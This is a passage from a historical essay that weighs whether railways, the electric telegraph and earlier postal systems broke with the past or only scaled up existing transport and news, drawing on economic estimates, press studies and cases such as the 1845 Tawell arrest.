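Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate also depends on assumptions. They apply the surplus they found in manufacturing to farming as well, and without that step the loss falls from 26.7 to 16.5 percent. If the census missed some costs, such as the unpaid work of owners, the surplus was smaller than it looks. Their margin of error, from 24.7 to 26.9 percent, covers only sampling error, which matters far less than the choice of assumptions.

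Their result on canals is harder to dismiss. When they added Fogel's 5,000 miles of hypothetical canals to the map, the loss fell only from 26.7 to 23.5 percent. Doubling railway rates would have caused a loss of 8.7 percent, so railways at twice the price were a much better substitute for the existing ones than canals were.

They also estimated that productivity in 1890 would have been 22.3 percent lower if railway building had stopped in 1850, 15.6 percent lower if it had stopped in 1860, 9.9 percent lower if it had stopped in 1870, and 2.6 percent lower if it had stopped in 1880. Americans laid about 70,000 miles of track in the 1880s, more than in the previous two decades together, but the new track raised productivity much less.

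### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Place and year | What stays the same without railways | Loss, percent of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel, all freight | United States, 1890 | Every shipment | At most 4.7 |
| Hawke, freight | England and Wales, 1865 | Every shipment | 4.1 |
| Leunig, passengers | England and Wales, 1865 | Every journey | 5 |
| Leunig, passengers | England and Wales, 1912 | Every journey | 14 |
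| Donaldson and Hornbeck, farmland | United States, 1890 | Workers' living standards | 3.2 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, productivity | United States, 1890 | Total population | 5.5 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, productivity | United States, 1890 | Workers' living standards | 26.7 |

The figures in the last two rows exclude the direct cost of worse transport, so they come on top of something like Fogel's 2.7 percent. Even with population fixed, the total is about 8 percent, three times his figure.

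Assuming that the same goods would have moved without railways overstates what shippers would have paid, since they would have sent less at canal or wagon prices. But it also leaves out the farms and workshops that cheap transport made possible. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) links at least a quarter of the growth in the Midwest's cultivable land during the 1850s directly to the railway, and possibly two-thirds or more. Fogel believed that holding traffic fixed gave an upper limit, but it did not if those farms and workshops produced more than they cost.

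Railways may also have allowed some firms and cities to form that otherwise would not have. Paul David argued in 1969 that many industries produce more cheaply as they grow, so railways, by widening markets, could have brought gains ten times the social saving, but he named no such industry. Leunig suggests Sears, whose mail-order business, with a 786-page catalogue in 1897, could not have worked with canal boats. Cheap transport also allows firms to locate near one another, which may bring further gains. According to Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu, this effect was still small in Britain in 1911 because canals had already let industry settle in sensible places.

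### Scaling, with a limit

Calculating a social saving means assuming that people could have done everything the railway did in some other way, at a price. The method can therefore measure scaling but can't detect a rupture. Fogel reached this limit with remote farms, where the cost of wagon transport was so unrealistically high that he had to base his estimate on the land that would have been abandoned instead of on shipments.

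The two studies of market access allow farms, people and workshops to disappear if the railways are removed, so they come closer to estimating what the old transport could have supported. Yet Hornbeck and Rotemberg's findings look very much like scaling. In counties whose market access improved, farming and manufacturing grew together. There were more workshops, but they were about the same size as before and showed no clear sign of using better methods. The largest estimate of the railways' value therefore measures how much more of the same economy they made possible.

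That finding comes from comparing counties with one another, so it would miss a change that reached every county at once, such as a national mail-order firm or a new way of running large companies. Hornbeck and Rotemberg say they leave out the management practices that railway companies developed, the movement of workers within cities, and any inventions that larger markets encouraged. Historians who call the railway a rupture usually mean changes like these, along with changes in how people experienced distance. None of the estimates measures these changes, and a percentage of national income may not be the right way to measure them.

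## Did railways change how people experienced time and distance?

The German cultural historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch, in *Railroad Space and Railroad Time*, a chapter of his book *The Railway Journey* (1977), argues that trains disoriented their first passengers, who had learned to judge distance from coach travel. A coach followed the road over every hill, and passengers judged how far they had come by the hours they had travelled and the land they had crossed. This way of judging no longer worked on a train, which ran along its own levelled track at about three times the speed.

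### What passengers lost and gained

Schivelbusch thinks the main loss was the country between stations. The French writer Charles Dunoyer complained in 1840 that railways were useful only at their stations and gave the places in between nothing but a spectacle. The critic John Ruskin compared the passenger to a parcel. Schivelbusch also describes how speed blurred whatever lay close to the track, so passengers learned to look at the distant landscape as a panorama, or gave up looking and read.

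When lines opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans in 1843, the poet Heinrich Heine wrote that "Space is killed by the railways, and we are left with time alone." He felt as if the North Sea were breaking against his door. The shock doesn't seem to have lasted. About thirty years later, the poet Stéphane Mallarmé described Parisians who travelled south for the winter without paying attention to the landscape.

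Passengers gained access to more places. By 1850 some London businessmen lived 15 to 20 miles from their offices and came in by train every morning. The middle classes took over seaside towns in southern England from the aristocracy, who moved on to Scotland, Ireland and the Lake District. Schivelbusch says that places lost their "aura" as they became easier to reach, using the critic Walter Benjamin's term for the uniqueness of a thing in its own setting. But he also quotes Marcel Proust, who preferred the train to the motor car because it carried him from one place to another in a single sweep and made the difference between them more intense. This fits badly with the idea that railways made places lose their identity.

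The argument also depends on how much people had enjoyed the slow journey. The eighteenth-century diarists the Cambridge researchers studied cared mostly about arriving unhurt. The handloom weavers who used to walk into Manchester once a week probably did not miss the space between home and the city.

### From a joke to a theory

People at the time called all this the "annihilation of space and time", a phrase that began as a joke. Litvine (2021), in *The Annihilation of Space*, traces it to Alexander Pope's 1727 mock guide to writing bad poetry, in which a lover begs the gods to "annihilate but space and time". British writers were still using it as an example of bad style in the 1820s. Americans then applied it to steamboats, and after 1830 it came back to Europe with the railways. In October 1838 Lord John Russell, a future prime minister, used it seriously at a dinner in Liverpool.

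Karl Marx turned the phrase into "the annihilation of space by time" in the *Grundrisse*, a manuscript of the late 1850s. He was writing about money tied up in goods, not passengers' feelings. In one of his examples, 100 thalers earn 5 percent each time the owner turns them into goods and back into money. Four rounds a year earn 20 thalers, as much as 400 thalers turned over once. Time on the road lengthens each round, so owners of capital have a reason to shorten it, and the further away their markets are, the more they need to. Marx added that cheap transport pays only with heavy traffic. He thought the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had become a necessity for Liverpool's cotton brokers and even more so for Manchester's manufacturers.

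In this sense the phrase describes scaling, since goods spend less and less time in transit. Marx's argument does not depend on anyone feeling disoriented. It also had no influence on how Victorians saw the railway, because the manuscript did not appear in English until 1973.

The geographer David Harvey argued in *The Condition of Postmodernity* (1989) that when businesses have more capital than they can invest profitably, they look for more distant markets and for ways to get their money back sooner. As a result, he said, life speeds up and faraway events start to matter at home, faster than people can adjust. Harvey called this "time-space compression" and wrote that it has come in "disconcerting and disruptive bouts", particularly during the crises since the mid-nineteenth century (quoted in Mooney 2010, *David Harvey's The Condition of Postmodernity*).

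Litvine's main objection is that Harvey's theory conflates the speed of economic connections with how people experience distance. Economists can measure how fast goods move or how quickly prices in two cities converge, but a faster connection does not necessarily make anyone feel that the world is smaller. *Time-Space Compression and the Geometries of Power* adds that colonised peoples must have felt something similar for centuries, as European goods arrived in their countries. If so, the feeling predates steam power and doesn't depend on speed.

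Litvine also doubts the suggestion in Harvey's theory that railways uprooted workers. Belgium built a dense network and sold cheap workers' tickets, and by 1900 more than a fifth of Belgian workers commuted by train. The railway let many of them work in a town without moving out of their village.

### How much does astonishment prove?

Historians who believe that railways transformed the sense of distance usually quote people who were amazed or appalled by the first trains. Litvine thinks these quotations come from a small, very vocal group. William Wordsworth wrote a sonnet in 1844 against a railway to Windermere, but most landowners who fought railways worried about the value of their property. The Duke of Wellington, whom historians often cite as an opponent, eventually made a great deal of money from railway shares. In the 1830s many people went to the London stations just to watch the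 trains come in.

To see what newspapers talked about, Litvine searched three collections of digitised British periodicals. The largest gave these results:

| | 1820–39 | 1840–59 | 1860–79 | 1880–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with "railway" as a keyword | 1,971 | 57,574 | 63,518 | 69,142 |
| Of these, with "accident" as a keyword | 129 | 3,822 | 8,014 | 7,680 |
| Of these, with "time" as a keyword | 2 | 4,463 | 6,717 | 1,441 |
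| Articles whose text mentions railways and "annihilation of space" or "annihilate space" | 1 | 35 | 10 | 9 |

Articles from the 1840s and 1850s mentioned accidents about a hundred times as often as the annihilation of space. But the search covered only two exact wordings and would have missed Russell's "annihilation of time and space". Nobody would expect a report on railway shares to discuss the nature of distance, either. Litvine says that accidents were by far the most frequent subject, but "time" appears in more articles than "accident" between 1840 and 1859, although the word is so common that it could mean almost anything. The counts show that the famous phrase was rare, but not that few people had the feeling it described.

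Writers who were astonished by railways still described a change of scale, dividing the old distances by three or by ten. In 1839 a contributor to the *Quarterly Review* imagined railways all over England and calculated that everyone would, in effect, move their chairs two-thirds of the way towards the fireside of the capital. The country would shrink to the size of one immense city, though every man's field would be as large as ever. The economist Constantin Pecqueur calculated that the whole of France would fit into the old region around Paris. In Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*, the card players at the Reform Club agree that the world has grown smaller because people can go round it ten times faster than a century earlier.

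Heine seems to have meant something more, and so did some scholars. The German economist Karl Knies published a study of the railways in 1853, and in 1857 he wrote of a "world-historical revolution in the means of communication" (quoted in Johnston 2021, *Networks of Modernity*). Because Knies had studied the subject, his opinion should count for more than a sonnet, but he had no way of knowing how far coaches and canals would have improved without steam.

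In *Girdling the Globe, Networking the World*, Karagöl (2013) studied the British press between 1838 and 1871 and found that Victorians had a more sophisticated understanding of time and distance than the phrase suggests.

Contemporaries' amazement at the railways is good evidence that travel had suddenly become much faster, as the timetables also show. It does little to establish that railways were a rupture, because people have also said that steamships, the telegraph and the jumbo jet were shrinking the world.

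### Faster for some

Trains and telegraphs made people notice local distances more. By 1859 trains had cut the journey from Munich to Augsburg to about a quarter of the coach time, but when a telegram announced the king of Bavaria's arrival that April, a messenger still had to carry it from Augsburg's telegraph office on foot. While he walked, the king's train could cover about 13 kilometres. The office had only two messengers for the day and night shifts, and the walk into town and back took 45 minutes on average. Ernst von Lerchenfeld, the official who nearly missed the king, complained that telegrams took three or four times as long to get from the office to the recipient as from London or St Petersburg to Augsburg.

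Johnston argues that space did not shrink for everybody. In 1851, for example, the authorities in Munich learned that a Hungarian revolutionary was in northern Bavaria and telegraphed the town of Bamberg. Officials in Bayreuth, the regional capital, had no telegraph and heard nothing, and the man escaped to Bohemia. At first, a standard telegram also cost as much as an average worker earned in a week.

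Some people were worse off because their neighbours now got news sooner than they did. In 1856 trading firms in Barmen, a textile town in the Rhineland, petitioned the Prussian government because their telegrams had to travel by post to and from the office in neighbouring Elberfeld. They probably got news sooner than before the telegraph, but their competitors in Elberfeld got it sooner still. In Straubing, in rural Lower Bavaria, the Saturday grain market opened at 8 am and traders did most of their business in the first hour or two, but the first telegrams arrived at 9.30 or later. A decade earlier the telegraph office's short opening hours had seemed sufficient. After the town petitioned in 1860, it got a full daytime service within weeks.

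Most of Johnston's evidence concerns the telegraph, so applying it to railways involves some guesswork, but access to railways was probably uneven too. In Leunig's timetables, trains on minor British routes in 1910 were only about as fast as the average train of 1850, and villages without a station still depended on carts. This unevenness counts against any claim that "people" in general came to experience distance differently at a particular time. It does not disprove a rupture, because something can be new in Munich and absent from eastern Bavaria.

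### Standard time

Standard time is the strongest candidate for a change in kind. Before the railways, each town set its clocks by the sun. The earth turns one degree every four minutes, so clocks in Reading, about one degree west of London, ran four minutes behind London's. This difference did not matter to travellers on a coach journey of around five hours.

Railways needed to keep a single time along each line, for two reasons. If a timetable gave each station's local time, a train that took 70 minutes in both directions would appear to take 66 minutes going west and 74 coming back. Mistakes could also be dangerous, because two drivers on the same line whose watches differed by four minutes would disagree by two miles about where a train travelling at 30 miles an hour ought to be.

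In the 1840s each British railway company began to impose a single time on its own lines. Every morning an Admiralty messenger handed a watch showing the correct time to the guard of the Irish Mail at Euston station in London. At Holyhead the guard passed the time on to officials on the Dublin boat, and the watch returned to London on the mail train. Once the companies began to cooperate, they adopted Greenwich time on all lines. Greenwich time became the general standard only in 1880.

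The problem was worse in the United States, where railways used 75 different times in 1875. One station in Buffalo had three clocks showing different times, and one in Pittsburgh had six. On 18 November 1883 the American and Canadian companies switched to time zones an hour apart, four of which covered the United States (Schivelbusch misdates this to 1889). The companies agreed on the zones among themselves, and Congress did not make them law until 1918.

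In October 1884 delegates from 25 countries met in Washington and recommended the meridian through Greenwich as the starting point for measuring longitude. They also proposed a universal day for people to use where convenient, and left countries free to keep their local times. The conference did not divide the world into time zones, although Schivelbusch writes that it did. In 1891 Germans still kept five different times. Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke wanted a single time for military transport and for national unity, and Germany adopted one in 1893.

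Other countries took much longer. In an interview with Shenk for *Booked*, a series in *Dissent* magazine, the historian Vanessa Ogle, who wrote *The Global Transformation of Time* (2015), said there was no system of time zones outside Europe and North America before the mid-twentieth century. Colonial governments in Africa often chose a time that differed from Greenwich by half an hour or twenty minutes because it suited them better. For almost fifty years, Indian nationalists in Bombay resisted what they considered British time. The Second World War and the growth of aviation finally made hour-wide zones normal, after the movement that had campaigned for them had disappeared.

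There is still a good case for calling standard time a rupture, at least in countries with dense railway networks. Noon had meant the moment when the sun was highest. Under standard time, clocks followed a meridian that might be hundreds of miles away, so noon could come half an hour before or after that moment. More coaches would not have led people to arrange their lives this way. The means were old, since a guard with a watch was enough to carry the time and ships already kept Greenwich time for navigation. But standard time changed how people coordinated their activities, and almost nobody has gone back to solar time.

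Railways changed the clocks more than they changed how people thought about time. At first, people used railway time to catch trains and kept using local time alongside it. In Augsburg, the town clocks often differed by five to ten minutes from the station clock, which kept Munich time. The difference in longitude between the two cities accounts for less than three of those minutes, so the town clocks were probably inaccurate.

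Ogle had expected to agree with the historian E. P. Thompson, who argued in 1967 that factory work had taught people to think of time as abstract and uniform by the early nineteenth century. She changed her mind after reading early twentieth-century debates about daylight saving. Workers, officials and legislators assumed that if the clocks changed, meals, working hours and even railway timetables would have to move to stay at the same "actual" time as before. She concluded that workers had accepted factory discipline without thinking of time as abstract and uniform, and that capitalism did not need uniform time to spread. Few capitalists campaigned for uniform time, and the campaigners were mostly a small group of scientists, observatory directors and railway officials.

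People also continued to keep religious time, which could incorporate new technology without being replaced by railway time. Around 1910, Muslim scholars debated whether a judge could declare the start of the Ramadan fast based on a telegram reporting that someone in a remote province had seen the new moon.

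## Was the electric telegraph a break where railways and newspapers were not?

A telegram could cross a country without anybody carrying it. One clerk turned the words into electrical pulses, and another turned them back at the other end. Historians call this dematerialization, because information now travelled as signals instead of with a person or an object. Wenzlhuemer, whose account of the telegraph rests on the idea, admits that a physicist would object to the word but thinks it accurate enough for historians.

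Telegrams arrived sooner than any person or cargo could, so people could send instructions ahead of travellers and goods already on their way. Wenzlhuemer argues that this ability to get ahead of transport, more than speed itself, made the telegraph a change in kind.

### A murderer on the 7.42

On the evening of New Year's Day 1845, John Tawell poisoned his mistress, Sarah Hart, at her house near Slough, about 18 miles west of London. Witnesses saw a man dressed as a Quaker leave. A local vicar guessed that he would head for the railway, went to the station and saw him leave on the 7.42 to London. The superintendent telegraphed a description to Paddington, the London terminus, with orders to have him watched. A reply soon came that the man had arrived and left by omnibus, with a Sergeant Williams on board. Police later arrested Tawell in a coffee house, and he was hanged in March.

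Wenzlhuemer points out that without the telegraph, Tawell would have reached London long before news of the murder could. A fugitive on a stagecoach had been less safe, because a rider with fresh horses could overtake the coach. The telegraph therefore removed a lead that the railway had given fugitives. Wenzlhuemer dismisses riders and carrier pigeons as impractical, which is fair for a business that needs to send messages all day but less so for a single murder. Still, a rider travelled only a few miles an hour faster than a coach, while the telegram reached Paddington when Tawell's train had nearly the whole journey left.

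Railway companies let the inventors William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone put up wires beside their tracks before the companies saw much use for the telegraph. They later used it to manage single-track lines, but this is weaker evidence of a rupture than the Tawell case. The telegraph was a cheaper alternative to laying a second track, which a company with enough money could already do.

### Three orders for coffee

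The historian Birgitte Holten, whose conference paper Wenzlhuemer summarises, compared three purchases of Brazilian coffee by European or North American merchants. In 1845 the merchant sent out a ship with detailed instructions and waited for it to come back. Some merchants put a representative, called a supercargo, on board to do the buying. If the harvest had been poor, or rain had held up the mule trains from the interior, the ship lay idle in Rio or the captain loaded whatever coffee he could get. Some captains made an unplanned trip to the Cape Verde Islands for salt, and were still doing so in the mid-1860s.

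By 1874 a cable crossed the North Atlantic, but the merchant in Holten's second case had no direct line to South America. He knew more about world markets than his predecessor but had hardly more control over his ship. By 1893 news of the Brazilian market reached Europe within days or hours. Merchants no longer had to fit out a ship, hire a supercargo and commit a huge sum to one voyage, because the trade had split into smaller transactions that they could arrange from the office.

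Holten credits the telegraph with making this possible. Three transactions spread over 48 years aren't enough to separate its effect from that of steamship lines or of the exporting firms that had been growing in Rio since the 1820s. But the mechanism is convincing, because a faster ship in 1845 would still have found the warehouse in Rio empty.

The telegraph also changed who made a living from trade. Müller and Tworek describe in *'The telegraph and the bank'* how merchants could keep track of their goods each time a ship reached a port, so they needed fewer middlemen abroad. At the same time, more brokers dealt in futures, contracts to buy or sell goods later at a price fixed now, which people could trade without seeing the goods. Ships remained out of reach between ports until wireless arrived around 1900.

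### Towers came first

People sent messages without a carrier long before 1844. Drums and fire beacons could relay signals agreed on in advance. The optical telegraph of the 1790s also had a code for composing new messages.

Wenzlhuemer calls the optical telegraph the direct forerunner of the electric one and concedes that a wider definition of telecommunication would include it. He leaves it out because it needed a clear view from each tower to the next. It did not work in bad weather or at night, so it would not have caught Tawell, who took his train after dark. It could cross water only where operators could see the far shore, and it took so many people to run that it appealed to few users apart from governments.

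If the break was that messages no longer needed a carrier, France had made it on land with its optical telegraph towers half a century before Morse. The electric telegraph extended it to more hours, places and customers. Much of that is scaling, though it was a new capability for a grain merchant who could never have used the towers. The oceans are different, because no number of towers could have carried a message from Ireland to Newfoundland.

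The electric telegraph also weakened the link between distance and delay. A letter generally took longer the farther it had to go. Distance still slowed telegrams by adding relay stations, but it no longer determined how long they took (Wenzlhuemer 2010, *Globalization, Communication and the Concept of Space in Global History*).

### The days already saved

Overseas news had been speeding up for decades before anybody laid an ocean cable. Kaukiainen (2001), in *Shrinking the world*, found that between 1820 and 1860 the time it took to arrive fell on average to about a third. His evidence came from *Lloyd's List*, a London shipping newspaper. For ports around the world, he counted the days between a ship's arrival there and the appearance of the news in London. Laakso (2007), in *Across the Oceans*, gives his shortest times for several routes:

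| News to London from | Days in 1820 | Days in 1860 | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| Barbados | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| Buenos Aires | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| Valparaíso | 109 | 49 | 60 |
| Bombay | 121 | 25 | 96 |
| Calcutta | 128 | 35 | 93 |

Steamships began the improvement, first on short crossings and then on longer ones. Mail coaches also got faster, as did scheduled sailing ships on the North Atlantic until the late 1830s. Railways hardly helped within continental Europe before the late 1840s, although lines across the isthmuses of Suez and Panama later shortened the longest routes.

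Kaukiainen concludes that on most routes the gains made before the telegraph saved more days than the telegraph did afterwards. The table supports him on four of the six routes, all but Barbados and Buenos Aires. But counting days saved favours the earlier period, because the telegraph could save only the days that remained. News from Bombay took 25 days to reach London in 1860, so even an instant message could save only 25. In proportion, the telegraph gained far more. News from Bombay came about five times faster in 1860 than in 1820, and a telegram that took a whole day would have been 25 times faster again.

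Days are probably the right measure for a merchant whose money is tied up until he hears from abroad. They matter less to someone who wants a message to arrive before a ship does, since a steamer that carries both the letter and the cargo speeds up both equally.

By 1860, though, the letter and the cargo often travelled on different ships. Mail went by steamer because its users valued speed, while bulk goods moved from sail to steam only over several decades, according to Laakso. A merchant's letter to an agent in Bombay could therefore arrive well before a sailing ship that had left in the same week. This is a problem for Wenzlhuemer, because overseas messages could overtake goods before the cables. But they could travel no faster than the mail steamer, and the merchant had to wait just as long for the answer.

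Before regular steamers, an ordinary letter from Britain took five to eight months to reach India, and the wait for a reply could last two years, according to Müller and Tworek. Steamers cut the time to about six weeks each way, and the telegraph cut it to hours. Merchants still needed the post, because a telegram could not carry a bill of lading, the document that confirmed a shipment, or a bill of exchange, which paid for it.

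### Two thousand years' progress, or none

The largest measured break in the period is the Atlantic cable. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds that the 1858 cable brought a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, and the 1866 cable another of 1,335 years. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds that bandwidth multiplied by distance made no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

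Both results can be right, because the 1858 cable was faster than a ship only for short messages. It took about 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, or roughly six words an hour. At that rate 140 characters, about 25 words, took four hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week. But 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, and Grace estimates that anything longer than about that would have arrived sooner by ship. A 10,000-word report would have taken more than two months by cable.

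The ship had far more capacity than the cable. A steamer that carried 10,000 letters of 200 words each and crossed in ten days would have moved more than 8,000 words an hour, over a thousand times as many as the cable.

AI Impacts did not compare the telegraph with the coaches and mail ships that came before it. Its series for bandwidth and distance starts in 1840 and covers only telecommunications, so it can't show whether the telegraph was a jump. It does show fairly smooth progress from the telegraph to optical fibre, though this depends on the choice of curve. Optical fibre is a 27-year jump against a trend of steady percentage growth, but not against a curve whose growth rate rises over time. Since January 2023 the page has carried a notice of uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks are unlikely to change the conclusion.

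The message-speed figures have weaknesses too. AI Impacts chose the 140-character message length somewhat arbitrarily, and its records have a gap between 1493 and 1841. It also expected that measuring only the Atlantic would make a jump more likely, because this leaves out the optical telegraph and other land-only methods. The figure of 2,085 years is therefore very rough, but one ten times smaller would still be a large discontinuity. No plausible improvement in steamships would have delivered a message across the Atlantic in an afternoon.

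The 1858 cable failed after six weeks, and for the next eight years messages crossed the Atlantic by ship again. The 1866 cable was so much faster that the 1858 gain is almost invisible on Grace's graph. Yet the 1866 cable was fewer years ahead of the trend, presumably because the trend now included the first cable.

### "Telegrams by steamer" in Buenos Aires

The telegraph arrived gradually in Buenos Aires. *El mundo al instante* (Caimari, 2015) compared three of the city's newspapers with the archives of the French news agency Havas. Caimari found that foreign telegrams appeared in the papers years before the city had a cable to Europe, and took more than twenty years to become the main source of foreign news.

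The first European telegrams in Buenos Aires newspapers came partly by sea. In 1866 a cable linked the city with Montevideo, where ships from Europe stopped a day or two earlier. Correspondents there read the newspapers the ships brought and wired a summary across the river. Other "latest telegrams" had gone by wire to a European port and then spent two weeks on a ship. Editors still printed the hour and minute of dispatch, such as 9:05 a.m. in Paris, even though the news was two weeks old.

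A direct cable route opened in 1874 and cut the delay from two or three weeks to a few hours, but newspapers hardly changed because telegrams cost too much. Papers that subscribed to Havas in 1877 got a short column of telegrams, and the rest of the large page still depended on the mail. The balance between telegraph and mail shifted only in the 1890s, when cables could carry more, rival companies cut their prices and newspapers negotiated special rates. In 1897 *La Prensa* boasted that news from London reached it in barely fifty minutes.

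Editors also combined telegraph and ship to save money. A story might go by wire to Lisbon in two or three hours, cross to Pernambuco in Brazil by ship in fifteen days, and continue down the coast by wire at the cheaper regional rate. Readers therefore had to put together news of very different ages. In October 1899 *La Nación* reported by telegram that the Boers had occupied a town in Natal, while the mail from two newly arrived steamers described diplomats' efforts to prevent the war.

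Caimari calls instant news a horizon more than a reality. Her findings are strong evidence against a sudden break in what people in Buenos Aires read. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the cable made something new possible, since no combination of steamers could have brought London's morning news within the hour. But if a rupture requires people to actually use a new capability, the rupture in the city's newspapers came in the 1890s, not in 1874.

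### The newspapers that were supposed to die

In May 1845, a year after Morse's first line opened, James Gordon Bennett of the *New York Herald* predicted that the telegraph would kill many newspapers. Those that merely circulated news "must submit to destiny, and go out of existence", he wrote. He expected papers with their own ideas and opinions, including the *Herald*, to gain influence.

Readex's *Defying Destiny* explains why this seemed sensible. In the 1820s and 1830s, New York papers competed to get news first, using pony expresses and fast boats that met incoming ships. Bennett agreed to pay one source $500 for every hour he beat his rivals to news from Europe. With the telegraph, news would reach the telegraph office first, and editors would have to queue for it with everybody else. Merchants could wire each other privately and would no longer need a paper.

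Bennett had overlooked distribution. A telegraph line took a message to one office, but only a newspaper could put it in front of thousands of people. Readex adds that the telegraph made papers more attractive and increased their sales. But the telegraph changed what was in the paper more than how many people bought it. The number of copies printed in America grew at the same rate in the 1850s as in the 1840s, with neither the collapse that Bennett feared nor a clear boost.

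### Three men who had worked in one office

The telegraph changed the supply of news more than the number of newspapers. Bernhard Wolff and Julius Reuter worked for Charles-Louis Havas in Paris in the late 1840s, then started their own news businesses, Wolff in Berlin in 1849 and Reuter in Aachen, where he used pigeons to carry news. Reuter moved to London in 1851 and later ran his own telegraph line across Ireland, which got him American news eight hours before his competitors.

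In 1870 the three agencies formally divided the world between them. Each gathered news in its own territory and exchanged it with the other two, because covering everything by cable was too expensive for one firm. Havas, based in Paris, took South America and so came to supply the newspapers of Buenos Aires.

Havas was selling news before the electric telegraph, but three firms exchanging the world's news by wire was a very different arrangement from hundreds of editors posting each other their papers and clipping what they liked. More posting and clipping would not have produced it. Among the changes that affected newspapers, this is probably the best candidate for a rupture in organisation, and it depended on both the speed and the cost of the telegraph.

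The telegraph also made a newspaper's position in the network matter more than its geographic location. When Ulysses Grant, the former American president, died one morning in 1885, Havas's customers in South America heard late because the agency routed American news through Paris. The telegram arrived there too late for the agency to relay it before the night service went out. American agencies gradually learned to use the direct route from Galveston in Texas down the Pacific coast, and Havas lost ground to them.

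### Did the telegraph make trade grow?

Economists usually explain the growth of world trade in the late nineteenth century by lower tariffs, cheaper transport and monetary arrangements. Lew and Cater (2006), in *The telegraph, co-ordination of tramp shipping, and growth in world trade, 1870–1910*, found that trade also grew with the spread of the telegraph, even after they allowed for these explanations.

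They attribute this to tramp ships, which have no fixed route and go wherever there is cargo. An owner who could wire a captain at each port could send the ship straight to the next load. Ships spent less time in port and could travel farther between ports to pick up more valuable cargo. The same mechanism was at work in Holten's coffee trade, but this evidence covers many voyages. It supports the idea that the telegraph mattered because a message could arrive before the ship.

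A correlation like this could also arise because trade attracted cables. Müller and Tworek show that until the 1890s companies laid cables along routes where trade was already heavy, because they wanted customers who could afford to send telegrams. Busy routes would therefore have had good telegraph connections even if the telegraph had done nothing for trade. Laakso has a similar doubt about the faster mails that came before the cables, and thinks it is hard to show how much economic growth came from better communications.

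Telegrams were also expensive, so the cable can have had only a limited direct effect on most traders. Wenzlhuemer notes that for most of the century, intercontinental telegrams were used mainly by governments, international firms, the press and the very rich. Ordinary traders may still have benefited from lower freight charges if a shipowner used the cable well. Pacific cables would be a cleaner test, because their promoters wanted to open up markets there rather than serve existing ones, but the first was not finished until 1902.

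## Why do many historians of communication find continuity?

Many historians who have studied how news and people moved between 1825 and 1925 lean towards continuity. Kaukiainen showed that overseas news was speeding up well before the telegraph cables, and Johnston showed that telegrams still needed messengers on foot. Nerone and Raymond Williams both doubted the dates usually given for the beginning of the popular press. One explanation for this leaning is that there was in fact a lot of continuity. Another is that historians' working habits, such as the length of time they study or the opponents they have in mind, incline them to find it. Both are probably true to some extent.

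### The post before the railway

Behringer makes the fullest case for continuity in his account of the postal services that developed in Europe from the late fourteenth century. From 1380 the ruler of Milan placed fresh riders and horses at intervals along his roads, so that a message could keep moving day and night, with a time sheet attached. Instructions from 1425 told riders to go not quickly but like lightning, on pain of a thousand gallows.

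Persia and China had used relays too, but did not open them to the public. The Taxis family, who ran the post for the Habsburg rulers, began to take private letters and passengers in the early sixteenth century. Their contract of 1505 fixed the time from Brussels to Innsbruck at five days, and by the late 1530s their riders went between Antwerp and Venice every week. People began to use "a post" as a unit of distance, about 15 kilometres, or of time, the two hours a rider needed to cover it.

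The first printed weekly newspaper appeared in Strasbourg in 1605, about a century and a half after printing began. Behringer concludes that newspapers first needed a regular supply of news, which the post provided. In Leipzig, where several postal routes crossed, Timotheus Ritzsch published the world's first daily, six times a week, in the mid-seventeenth century. The imperial postmaster in Frankfurt published his own paper, and in 1626 he was selling 450 copies a week through other postmasters. Postmasters started only 15 percent of the newspapers of that half-century, though, while printers started 68 percent. The post mattered mainly because it supplied the news and delivered the papers.

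Behringer finds in writing about stagecoaches everything that Schivelbusch thought typical of early train travel, including shock at the speed, a vanishing landscape and a sense of being shut off from nature. Goethe, for example, described "flying" through southern Germany on newly built roads in 1786. Behringer also points out that Prussia made the time of the General Post Office in Berlin the official time of the whole kingdom in 1825, more than ten years before it had a railway. Express coaches carried this time in locked clocks to the towns along their routes. This weakens the case that standard time was a rupture only railways could have produced, because a coach network had already given one government a reason to set an official time that differed from local solar time. The official change doesn't show how many Prussians outside the post offices lived by Berlin time.

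Behringer calls the early modern change the "mother of all communications revolutions", according to Arndt's (2004) review of his book *Im Zeichen des Merkur*. In Behringer's view, railways, motorways, air routes, the telephone and the internet all built on it, down to details of organisation. Arndt was struck by how many of today's main roads and railway lines follow routes shown on a postal map of 1764.

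Railways took over timetables and tickets from the post, but they also did something new by carrying millions of people who had never bought a coach ticket. The theory is also hard to test because Behringer describes one ongoing revolution that contains smaller "media revolutions", so any later change can count as part of it.

### The American mail

Richard John makes a similar argument about the United States, over a much shorter period. Wosh (1998) reports in *Going Postal*, a review essay for archivists, that John called the decades before the telegraph possibly the "single most revolutionary era" in the history of American communications. Wosh agrees that later technologies confirmed shifts that the post had already brought about. The publisher's summary of John's book, *Spreading the News*, ranks the change the post brought as equal to those that came with the telegraph, the telephone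 and the computer.

The Post Office employed 69 percent of all federal civilian officers in 1816 and 79 percent in 1841, according to World History Encyclopedia's review of *Spreading the News*. In the summer of 1835, abolitionists in New York mailed about 175,000 items to the South, most of them made to look like magazines and addressed to named individuals. A mob broke into the Charleston post office and destroyed thousands of them, and the postmaster general backed the southerners who wanted such mail kept out. The abolitionists had put their case to strangers hundreds of miles away, and had frightened their government, without a telegraph and with hardly any railways.

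John's dates fit newspapers better than letters. In 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95 percent of the weight of the mail but brought in at most 15 percent of the revenue. Letter postage covered the rest. Henkin points out in *The Postal Age* that between 1816 and 1845 a one-sheet letter going more than 400 miles cost 25 cents, a quarter to a third of a labourer's daily wage. Some people avoided this charge by posting a marked newspaper for a cent to tell relatives that a parcel had arrived. Before postage became cheap, most Americans other than merchants did not use the mail regularly.

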